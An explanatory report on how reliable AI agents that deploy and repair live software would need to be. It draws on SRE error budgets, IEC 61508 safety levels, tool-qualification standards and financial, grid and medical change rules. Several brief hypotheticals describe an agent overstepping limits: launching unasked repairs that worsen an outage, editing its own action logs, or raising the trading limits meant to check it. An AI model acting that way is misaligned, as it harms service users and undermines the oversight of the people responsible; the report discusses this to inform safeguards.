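# AI agents in software deployment and operations: the reliability that regulated and high-stakes industries would require

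## What would be handed over, and what counts as reliable enough

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, and takes many steps towards a goal. Companies first used agents widely to write code. They now also use them in software operations, which covers releasing changes to live systems, monitoring those systems and repairing them when they break. Google's agent AI Operator investigates alerts and carries out repairs on its own for minor incidents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that an engineer must still approve its proposals for critical operations.

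Mistakes in deploying and running software reach the public quickly. A bad setting at a bank, for example, can stop card payments within minutes. Banks, grid operators, hospital suppliers and cloud providers therefore need to decide how reliable an agent has to be before it does this work, but they have no shared way to do so. Companies that run large internet services mostly follow site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google developed over two decades ago and in which engineers set measured reliability targets and accept some failure. Engineers who build emergency shutdowns or flight controls start from the harm a failure could do and set far stricter targets.

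### One change, from the file to the live service

Suppose customers of a payment company wait too long at checkout during busy hours. An engineer traces the delay to a limit of 40 open database connections for each running copy of the payment service, and wants to raise it to 60. The limit is set in the service's deployment configuration, the files that state how software is to run (versions, capacity, permissions, network routes and limits). Many companies write these files as code, for example in Terraform, and a tool then makes the live system match them. Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code.

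The engineer edits one line. A colleague reviews the change and merges it into the shared repository, and automated tests run. Then the rollout begins, releasing the change to the live system in stages. A careful company starts with a canary release, exposing a small share of machines or users to the change and watching for harm. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in one of Google's SRE handbooks, calls the part that receives the change the canary and the rest the control. Monitoring software compares errors and response times in the two. If the canary does much worse, the release system (or an engineer) performs a rollback, returning the service to its earlier configuration. If the two look alike, the rollout continues to the remaining machines.

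A faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it handles fails only 1% of all requests if it runs as a canary on 5% of traffic. Measuring the canary separately helps because an extra 1% can go unnoticed among a service's ordinary errors.

Canaries can also miss faults that appear only later in a rollout, and the connection limit is an example. Suppose the company runs 20 copies of the service, each copy uses its full allowance at peak, and the database accepts 1,000 connections. At 40 each, the copies use 800. With one canary copy at 60, they use 820, and every graph looks healthy. At full rollout they would need 1,200. From the eleventh copy onwards, the database starts refusing connections, which can affect copies with the old limit as well as those with the new one. Google warns that canary and control are imperfectly isolated because they often share a data store. A reviewer who knew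 the database's limit would have caught the fault by multiplying 20 by 60. A deterministic check, which is ordinary software that blocks a proposed action if it breaks a fixed rule, would also have caught it, provided that somebody had written the rule.

Changes like this one cause much of the trouble in live systems. Google traces most of its incidents to pushes of new programs or configuration, and its template *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

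### Where an agent could act

An agent could take over any of five jobs in this story: writing the file, approving it, running the rollout, diagnosing a failure and repairing it. Writing the file requires the least trust, because the agent needs only a copy of the repository and its mistakes still have to get past review, tests and the canary. Letting an agent approve the file removes one of those barriers. If one model both writes and approves, it may well overlook the same thing about the database twice, which is why Papapanagiotou and colleagues want the agent that writes code kept strictly separate from the agent that tests or reviews it. They say companies would automate approval because engineering organisations are aiming for up to four times as much code, and people who must read all of it line by line get tired and start approving without reading.

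The case for using an agent to run the rollout is weaker, because release software already compares the canary with the control and stops the rollout at fixed thresholds. In a shorter Google article also titled *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser state as a principle that successful automation without AI does not need replacing.

An agent needs only read access to diagnose a problem. When an alarm goes off, Google's AI Alert system spends about two minutes collecting logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and it cannot change anything. At Anthropic, the model Claude traced some missing tests to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off. A person switched the flag back, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that errors had returned to normal, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead a tired engineer, but a person has a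 chance to question it before anything is changed.

Repair means acting on the live system. In the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, the two engineers say their agents ask a person for permission before any action that alters production. Llamas contrasts production with the sandbox where a coding agent can try things out.

Actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them. In an interview with the IEEE Computer Society, an engineer named Debnath makes reversibility the first test for letting an agent act alone, and classes production changes with financial transactions as irreversible. That classification seems too coarse, since the payment company can set its limit back to 40 in minutes, while nobody can bring back a deleted database that had no backup. Even so, undoing a change does not recover lost sales or refund a customer who was charged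 twice. Rollback also gets harder as changes come faster. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that going back to yesterday's version may also remove a dozen later changes, including security fixes. An action's blast radius, meaning how much of a system and how many users it can affect if it is wrong, varies with the hour. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be harmless at night but dangerous at the regional peak.

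Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should respond first to every alert and page a person only for something "genuinely novel". *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a reliability engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, predicts that this will work in many cases, but warns that an agent that does not recognise its own limits may try a repair and make things worse. In the payment service, this could happen if an agent saw copies failing to get database connections, concluded that the connection limit was too low, and raised it from 60 to 80. The engineers who then came in would have two faults to untangle, perhaps while the agent was still trying repairs.

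### Service level objectives and error budgets

A service level objective is a stated target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests answered correctly in a month. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage and a 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes, according to Google's *Availability Table*. Services that are rarely down everywhere at once count requests instead of minutes. A 99.9% target then allows 1,000 errors per million requests.

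Partial failures use up the budget in proportion to the share of requests that fail. If the faulty release that fails 20% of requests runs for an hour on a 5% canary, it uses as much of the budget as 36 seconds of complete outage. An hour on the whole service would use as much as 12 minutes of complete outage.

Teams use the budget to decide when they may take risks. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has overspent its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except security fixes and urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (about eight minutes of complete outage at 99.9%), the team must write a review and fix the cause. At 99.99%, people can barely take part in the first response. Haria estimates that an engineer needs three or four minutes to reach a desk after an alert, and by then a full outage has used most of the 4.32 minutes allowed for the month.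 This is probably the best practical argument for letting agents act.

### Three candidate standards

People who favour human parity would let an agent do the work once it does no worse than the people who do it now. Haria calls what the human did in an incident "the right benchmark for the agent", and his team scores agents against the actions engineers took. British law has developed the idea furthest, for self-driving vehicles. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposes to hold them to the level of "careful and competent human drivers". It regards this as stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it fears that an even stricter standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought the level too low for such capable machines. Manufacturers replied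 that nobody had defined a higher level or could measure it.

Operations mostly lacks a human baseline to compare agents with. Haria says that for 99% of incidents, his team has no idea what the on-call engineer did to fix them. Agents also make different mistakes from people, as Surfing Complexity stresses. Even if agents fail only as often as people do, colleagues may find their stranger failures harder to foresee and clean up.

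Instead of comparing an agent with a person, an evaluation could compare a person working with an agent to a person working alone. Radpour (2026) argues for this approach in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, using laboratory safety as the example. Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an agent misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 6%, but if the agent misses everything the person misses, the pair still misses 20%. The argument applies to an agent that reviews configuration alongside an engineer, but much less to one that acts alone.

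Supporters of error budgets apply them regardless of who or what made a change. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's first SRE book, argues that past a certain point more reliability harms a service, because each further improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the last and users do not notice it. Someone using a 99% reliable phone cannot tell whether a service is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable. Releases continue while budget remains, so on this view an agent may fail as often as the budget allows. Malesevic and Heiser add that the agents themselves need strict reliability targets, with a manual or automated fallback.

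The error budget does not account for the kind of harm a failure causes. Google compares a contacts application that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would shut the service down in the second case. A payment service that charges a customer twice may well record both charges as successful requests.

Safety engineers set reliability targets according to the harm a failure could cause. The standard IEC 61508 covers safety functions, which keep equipment in a safe state (an emergency shutdown, for example), and grades them into four safety integrity levels, each with its own tolerable range for dangerous failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites civil aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The paper proposes applying the same approach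 to agents because averages hide rare disasters. An agent may behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. One objection is cost, since few payment services need the reliability of a flight control. Failure rates for individual components may also miss outages in which no component fails. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages of this kind, and the connection limit would be an example, since the service and the database both behaved as configured.

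### Why the same agent can pass and fail

An invented example shows how the standards can disagree. An agent makes 200 changes to the payment service in 30 days, and four of them each cause a five-minute outage, for a total of 20 minutes. The engineers who did the job before caused 30 minutes of outages a month, so the agent meets the human-parity standard. It also meets a 99.9% availability target, but its downtime is more than four times what a 99.99% target allows. If the engineers had caused only ten minutes a month, the agent would fail on parity while staying well within the 99.9% target.

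If an agent with the same record configured hospital equipment, perhaps one failure in a hundred could injure a patient. That would be one dangerous failure in 18,000 hours, about 55,000 times the rate that aviation tolerates for catastrophes. This rate would be too high even if the agent did better than the previous staff.

Meeting the safety-function rate does not ensure that an agent meets the other two. An agent that shuts down the payment service whenever it is in doubt will never charge anyone twice, but it could use up the month's downtime budget in a single morning.

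### Rates per task, per change and per hour

Agents are usually evaluated by their success rate per task, such as solving 90 of 100 test problems. Operations teams track the change failure rate, which is the share of changes to production that cause a failure needing repair. Safety engineers often use dangerous failures per hour. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is measured per task, the second per change and the third per hour.

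The change failure rate depends on how many bad changes the checks stop, as well as on how often the agent gets tasks right. Suppose an agent gets 90% of tasks right, each change is one task, and review, tests and canary releases stop 95 of every 100 bad changes. The change failure rate is then 0.5%. If each change instead takes five tasks, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent, only 59% of changes come out right and the change failure rate rises to about 2%. Both figures assume the checks catch an agent's mistakes as often as they catch a person's.

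A failed task may also do no harm, as when the agent gives up and pages an engineer, while an agent can complete its task and delete something important on the way. Rabanser and colleagues add that predictability matters. If an agent always fails on the same known tenth of tasks, people can work around it, but they can't if it fails on a random tenth, even though it scores 90% in both cases. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

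Converting a failure rate per change into a rate per hour requires knowing how often changes happen. At 200 changes in 30 days, a change failure rate of 0.5% means one failure in 720 hours. If the company makes four times as many changes, the growth that Papapanagiotou and colleagues are preparing for, it gets four failures in the same time, even though the agent's failure rates per task and per change stay the same. An agent that makes one change a year and gets it wrong half the time has a very low hourly failure rate, because it is idle nearly all year.

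For a safety target, one must then multiply by the share of failures that are dangerous, and for an error budget by how long each failure lasts and how many requests it affects. A benchmark score contains none of these quantities. Most of them depend on how often the company changes its systems, what its checks catch and what its software controls.

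## Failure rates that safety engineering requires

Safety engineers count dangerous failures either per hour of operation or per occasion when a protective function has to act. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies in any industry. Committees for chemical plants, cars and other fields have modeled narrower standards on it.

### The four safety integrity levels

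IEC 61508 has two scales for its four safety integrity levels, one for functions that rarely have to act and one for functions that act often or all the time.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
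| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A dangerous failure leaves people without the protection they were relying on. If an emergency shutdown system stops a plant for no reason, the company loses money, but engineers class the failure as safe.

Engineers call a function low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so engineers rate it by the probability that it fails when needed. A high-demand function has to act more than once a year, and a continuous one keeps equipment safe throughout normal operation, as a speed limiter does. Engineers rate both by failures per hour because a failure soon leads to harm. The two scales roughly agree at the boundary of one demand a year. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten will fail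 about once in ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of part 1 of the standard's third edition, sets the lowest target for a single system at 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC regards these figures as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

The hypothetical agent that dangerously misconfigured hospital equipment once in 18,000 hours would have a failure rate of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than five times the maximum allowed for SIL 1, the least strict level.

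### From a hazard to a level

The level depends on what else protects people from the hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company fills oxygen cylinders for hospitals, and its storage vessel can burst if the pressure climbs too far. A safety function shuts off the feed at 18 bar. The ordinary control system lets the pressure reach 18 bar about once in five years, and the company decides it can tolerate at most one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown would have to act about 4,000 times in that period. If it were the only protection, it could fail only once in those 4,000 times, a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and would need SIL 3.

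Now suppose the vessel also has a cheap mechanical relief valve that fails one time in a hundred. If the valve and the electronic shutdown fail independently, the shutdown may fail one time in 40, a hundred times as often as it could without the valve, and SIL 1 is enough.

IEC does not prescribe a level for any particular function, or a method for determining one. Part 5 of the standard illustrates several methods, some of which use numbers, as here, while others use categories (IEC, 2026).

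The company must then show that its shutdown is reliable enough. Suppose the shutoff valve sticks open at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody can tell until the yearly test. A valve that sticks between tests stays stuck for half the year on average. The average probability that the valve is stuck at any given moment is therefore the hourly rate times half the hours in a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, which is about 0.9%. The company can tolerate 2.5%, so the valve is reliable enough.

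### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for failures with more severe outcomes. For large aeroplanes, the limit is about one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for failure conditions that could cause a crash, 10⁻⁷ for those classed as hazardous and 10⁻⁵ for those classed as major.

The strictest target, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, comes from accident records. Aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators took the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour as the limit for all systems together and divided it equally among an assumed 100 or so potentially catastrophic failure conditions. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, to which several components (or a component and a configuration file) may contribute. Regulators also require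 that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

Car makers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. At grade D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours.

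### Design faults have no failure rate

Usually nobody has measured SIL 3 software and found less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The rates apply mainly to random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, whose frequency engineers can estimate from records of similar parts.

Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or settings, not because it wears out, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call these failures systematic. In its draft standard, IEC states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified", but a company may treat the target failure rate as achieved if it meets all of the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling design faults. IEC bases these requirements on industry experience and judgement.

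IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how rigorously it was developed. It calls this grade systematic capability and also numbers it from 1 to 4. Each higher grade calls for more demanding techniques. For grades 1 and 2, for example, the 2010 edition recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program, and for grades 3 and 4 it highly recommends them.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, works similarly. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. For level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The standard assigns no failure rate to any level and warns engineers not to treat a level as a failure rate.

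A wrong setting is a systematic fault too. If somebody types 28 bar instead of 18 in the oxygen plant's configuration, the shutdown will fail every time until someone finds the error. The yearly test may miss it if the technician checks the shutdown against the number in the file. Suppose one configuration change in a hundred leaves a wrong limit in place until the next change. Averaged over many changes, this adds one percentage point to the probability that the shutdown fails when needed, which is more than the sticking valve adds.

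Evidence about AI agents consists mostly of success rates, which earn software limited credit under IEC 61508. A record of trouble-free operation can count as evidence, and IEC (2026) lists new wording and examples on "proven in use" among the third edition's changes. But the stricter levels would need far more operating history than most companies could collect. Companies usually rely instead on evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software. Experience with that approach comes from programs that people wrote to a specification, so it only weakly supports assuming that a trained neural network with similar paperwork would be equally safe.

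### An agent that writes the configuration

A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program, so IEC 61508 covers the software tools used to build safety systems as well as the systems themselves. EVS (2010), the Estonian edition of part 3, states that this includes tools used to configure a safety-related system. An agent that writes the oxygen plant's pressure limit into a file, and has no connection to the plant, resembles what the standard calls an off-line support tool, which cannot directly influence the safety-related system while that system is running.

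The standard sorts off-line tools into three classes by what an error in the tool could do. The last column of the table applies the class definitions to agents.

| Class | What an error in the tool could do | Ordinary example | Work for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the running program or its data | Text editor | Scheduling reviews of the configuration |
| T2 | Leave an existing fault undiscovered | Program that measures test coverage | Reviewing an engineer's configuration |
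| T3 | Put a fault into the running program or its data | Compiler | Writing the configuration |

Tool qualification is the evidence that a tool is fit for such use. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, defines the aim in *Test tool qualification for functional safety* as an acceptably low risk that a tool's error affects safety. The risk can be low because the tool makes few errors or because its errors cannot reach the product. For an agent, one of these conditions would be much harder to meet than the other.

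To show that the agent makes few errors, a company would first need a document that defines what the agent should do. A tester can check whether the agent followed the instruction "Copy the approved limits from the hazard analysis into this file and change nothing else", but not whether it followed "Configure the plant sensibly". For a T3 tool, the company must then produce evidence that the tool behaves as documented, through validation tests and a history of successful use in similar work. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, also lists built-in error detection and development to a safety standard among the ways to justify a tool.

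The 2010 edition requires companies to qualify every new version of a tool. A company can reuse the evidence for the old version if it can show that the differences do no harm and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant new faults. This is manageable for a compiler with a list of changes, but nobody can write such a list for two versions of a large language model. The company would have to keep the model, its instructions and its tools unchanged, and qualify the replacement from scratch when the provider withdrew that version.

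The other route is to verify everything the agent produces. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 sets five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool that writes part of a level A program needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output, and its developer must work almost as rigorously as the program's own developers. A large language model seems unlikely to reach TQL-1, because its behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters that nobody can trace to written requirements.

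A tool that can miss an error but not introduce one needs TQL-5, the least demanding level. It needs TQL-4 if a company developing level A or B software also relies on it to skip another safeguard. For the oxygen plant, this suggests letting the agent write the file and having a short deterministic check compare every value with the approved list. The company would qualify the check and treat the agent as untrusted.

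Checking an agent's output against rules works well when people can state the right answer in advance. A pressure limit is a single number, but a file of network routes may depend on hundreds of other settings, and writing complete rules for it could take as long as writing the file. Without complete rules, engineers would have to review the agent's output in full, and the agent would save them only the drafting.

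### An agent that acts on the running system

Once an agent can log in to the live controller and change it, the rules for off-line tools no longer apply. The 2010 edition defines a tool that can directly influence a safety-related system at run time as an on-line support tool and counts it as part of the system's software. The agent would need the systematic capability required for the function's level, with the accompanying specifications, design records and tests.

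The same edition lists "artificial intelligence" for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 or 4, along with dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges a system while it runs. Together, the two techniques quite closely describe what an agent does when it repairs a live service. Both entries predate today's language models, and a company can still use a technique with this rating if it justifies the choice to its assessor.

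Speed matters less in safety-related systems than in online services, where it is the best practical argument for letting an agent act. Even a one-line edit to a safety-related system counts as a modification, so somebody has to authorise it, analyse its effect on safety and repeat the affected checks before the function returns to use. If the shutdown function has a fault, the plant can usually go to its safe state and stay there until people repair it. A payment service has no equivalent safe state, because stopping is the failure its owner wants to avoid.

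For these reasons, a company would do better to keep the agent out of the safety function and use it on the ordinary control system. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three arrangements for using AI in a safety-critical system. A simpler back-up without AI can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. A supervisor can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe; for example, a deterministic check could refuse any limit above 18 bar. Where neither is possible, several AI components can vote, with an added safety margin.

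Voting seems the least convincing of these for operations agents, because three copies of one model may all misread the same log. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend different development teams, training data, hardware and problem formulations, but a company that rents its models from one or two providers could not easily arrange that.

An agent kept outside the safety function can still make mistakes that force the function to act more often. Suppose the agent retunes the oxygen plant's compressors, and the pressure now reaches 18 bar once a year instead of once in five years. If the relief valve still fails one time in a hundred, the shutdown must fail no more than once in 200 times (0.5%), which requires SIL 2. With a shutdown that only met the earlier limit of one failure in 40, the expected interval between bursts could fall from 20,000 years to 4,000. The company could test the shutoff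 valve every six months, which would cut its failure probability from 0.9% to about 0.44%. The shutdown's software would also need the rigour of systematic capability 2, which more frequent testing cannot provide.

The same arithmetic gives the agent a target. If it makes 200 changes a month and is allowed to cause one such pressure rise a year, at most one change in 2,400 can go wrong in that way. That rate is hard to achieve, but a company could hope to observe it, unlike one failure in 10,000 years. The separate shutdown and the relief valve provide the rest of the protection. The company would still need them with a very good agent, because the 2010 edition does not let it assume that a control system outside the safety function fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To claim a lower rate, the company has to develop the control system as a safety-related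 one.

Most of the files that a bank or cloud provider changes fall outside these rules. IEC 61508 mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, although IEC notes that companies can also use it where a failure would have serious economic consequences. The owner of a payment service may therefore choose to compare its failure rate with the SIL table. The rules are more directly relevant to a grid operator's protection equipment and to software that can change a patient's treatment, because failures there can harm people.

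### How the standards now classify AI

Until recently the mature safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 of January 2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes, offered a first general scheme for sorting uses of AI by what the AI does and how well engineers can assure the technology. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

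The usage levels run from A to D and fit an agent's two roles fairly well. Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system. At A1 the AI can make decisions automatically, and at A2 it cannot, as in some diagnostic uses. Level B covers AI that people use only during development, including off-line tools, and is divided similarly. An agent that writes the oxygen plant's pressure limit would be at level B, and one that changes the live shutdown would be at A1. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often the function has to act. The compressor agent belongs at this level. It would be at level D only if the company separated it so that it could not affect the shutdown at all.

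The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, they can identify extra methods that make up for what those standards lack. No such methods are known for class III, so when TR 5469 appeared, it offered no way to use class III technology at levels A, B or C. Class III technology can be used only at level D, where the separation provides the safety.

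Different parts of one AI system can fall into different classes. The ordinary program libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the report expects deep learning models to be class II or III. A general-purpose language model that chooses its own steps looks like class III, because nobody can specify in advance what it should do in every situation. The case for class II is stronger if the same model can only copy approved values into a file and the result is completely checked. But assessors don't have to accept that argument, and the certification company Nemko Digital points out that the report does not translate an AI system's measured performance into a SIL.

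The scheme also assumes, for levels A to C, that learning takes place only during development. Some operations agents keep notes on past incidents and consult them in later ones. It is unclear whether this counts as learning in service, but because of these notes an agent may behave differently from when the company tested it.

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in part 1 of a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, part 1 covers AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety functions, as well as AI inside them. It should therefore cover agents that write configuration. The series is still in draft. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

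### Edition 3 of IEC 61508 and the aviation standard

The third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to define its scope in terms of these classes. In the 2025 draft of part 1, the standard applies to class I technology directly and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. The clause mentions class III only in a note that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs any of the three. A supplier could therefore advertise SIL-rated computers for running a language model without having shown anything about the model. The draft scope of part 3, which BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment, names all three classes, but it is too poorly worded to settle how the standard applies to them.

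Voting on the final text of parts 1, 3 and 5 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to write the standard, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition remains current. If the final scope keeps the draft's wording and edition 3 comes out before TS 22440, companies will have no complete set of requirements for class II technology in the meantime.

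The changes to part 3 may affect companies that want agents to write configuration more. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for off-line support tools, in a separate annex. The 2025 IEC draft makes that annex binding and includes clauses on planning a tool's use and qualification, and on classifying the tool by its context of use. The edition also adds requirements on regression testing, the repeating of earlier tests after a change. For part 1, IEC lists minimum levels of independence for the people who verify and assess a system. A company that wanted one agent to write a configuration and another, built on the same model, to approve it would have to explain how the two could be independent.

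Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning either. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write standards for the industry, have been developing one together since 2019, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 their committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should follow by the end of June 2027.

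ED-324 covers machine learning built into aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industrial best practice for developing and certifying such AI. An agent that only wrote a configuration file for an aircraft system would not itself be built into the aircraft, so its developers would presumably still have to follow DO-178C and DO-330.

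## What regulators require when a live system is changed

Financial, energy and medical regulators have their own rules on changes to the many live systems that IEC 61508 doesn't cover. These rules mostly cover who approves a change, how the company tests it and what the company records. They rarely limit how often changes may fail.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed rules on changes. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges, clearing agencies and other central market systems, and the market access rule, which covers brokers that send orders to exchanges. Grid operators follow CIP-010-4, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation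 (NERC). Medical device makers can agree a predetermined change control plan with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Rule | Who must approve a change | Record that must exist | Limits in figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | A function independent of those that request and make the change | Purpose, scope, timeline, expected outcome, fall-back procedure | None on failed changes |
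| Regulation SCI | Not specified; the firm designs its own controls | Quarterly report to the SEC on material changes | Plans for two-hour recovery of critical systems after a wide-scale disruption |
| Market access rule | Not specified; the chief executive certifies the controls each year | Description of the controls, results of a yearly review | Limits on orders, which the broker chooses |
| CIP-010-4 | Whoever has the authority at the utility | Authorisation, updated baseline, results of security checks | 30 days to update the baseline |
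| FDA change control plan | The FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer each change | The plan and the test results | Pass marks that the manufacturer proposes |

The figures in the last column are deadlines, recovery times or limits that a company proposes for itself. A supervisor can treat repeated outages as evidence of inadequate procedures, but a bank can't look up in advance how many outages would lead to that finding.

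### Banks and exchanges

The EU rules apply to all changes to software, hardware, systems or security parameters, whatever their scale, so they cover an edit that raises a payment service's connection limit from 40 to 60. The bank must check the edit against its security requirements, test it and document it. The bank must also have a procedure for aborting or reversing the edit, and somebody responsible for doing so.

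An agent could request the change, write the record, run the tests and carry out the rollout, and its records might well be fuller than a hurried engineer's. But approval has to come from an independent function.

The agent would also need its own account rather than an engineer's login, because the bank must be able to tell at all times which user performed an action. Users may have only the access their work requires, and the bank must review access to systems behind critical functions at least every six months. It must also log changes and protect the logs against tampering, so it would have trouble justifying to a supervisor an agent that could edit the record of its own actions.

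The European Commission expects banks to keep live systems strictly separate from development and testing systems. Banks may test on live systems only in exceptional circumstances, with justification and approval. A canary release of an already tested change probably does not count as such a test, though the Commission's regulation does not mention canary releases. Having an agent try one setting after another on the live payment service until the errors stop looks much more like a test.

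A bank may assess and approve emergency changes after they have gone live. This is the easiest route for an agent that repairs a service at night, before an engineer is available. But the regulation does not define an emergency or limit how many a bank may declare. If an agent made 50 emergency repairs a month and people approved each one the next morning, the exception would have become the normal procedure, and a supervisor would probably object.

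Regulation SCI leaves more to the firm. An exchange must test every change before implementing it and have internal controls over changes, but no clause requires a separate approver. Each quarter, it must report its completed, ongoing and planned material changes, and it writes its own criteria for what is material. Planned changes would be hard to report a quarter ahead if an agent decided each day what to change, although small repairs would seldom be material.

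An exchange must notify the SEC immediately once "responsible SCI personnel" have reason to believe that a significant disruption has occurred, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The regulation defines these people as the senior managers responsible for the system and anyone they designate. If an agent detects and repairs a serious fault at 3 a.m. and the manager reads its report at 9 a.m., the regulation does not settle whether the duty to report began at 3 or at 9.

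The market access rule effectively requires deterministic checks. A broker must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if the order exceeds a preset credit limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. In practice, only software is fast enough to do this. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, after a faulty software release in 2012.

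With such controls in place, an agent could repair trading software without being trusted to get every repair right. But it should not be able to raise the limits, because a single mistake could then both cause bad orders and remove the protection against them.

### Grid equipment and medical devices

CIP-010-4 requires a utility to keep a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on a control system. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline. It then has 30 calendar days to update the record, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3*. Before the change, it must work out which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards verify that they still work. For the most critical systems, it must also test the change first where technically feasible, and check for unauthorised changes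 at least every 35 days.

If an agent fetched software for an update, the utility would have to verify the software's source and that nobody had altered it, where a method exists for doing so. *CIP-010-4 R1* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation by a Texas grid regulator, identifies this requirement as an area of focus. A new threshold in a settings file, however, may not change the baseline, in which case the authorisation rule doesn't apply. The standard concerns cyber security, and a secure change can still disconnect a substation.

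The requirement does not specify who must approve a change. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include authorisation by the individual or group with the authority to give it, which suggests human approval, but the examples are not binding on utilities. A companion standard, CIP-004, requires training and a seven-year criminal history check for people with electronic access to important systems. A criminal history check cannot be applied to a language model, and the standard has no equivalent for software that chooses its own actions. The final draft of *CIP-010-5* (2024), NERC's successor to the change standard, keeps the purpose of preventing and detecting unauthorised changes.

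Medical device makers normally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks the maker to list the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new review each time.

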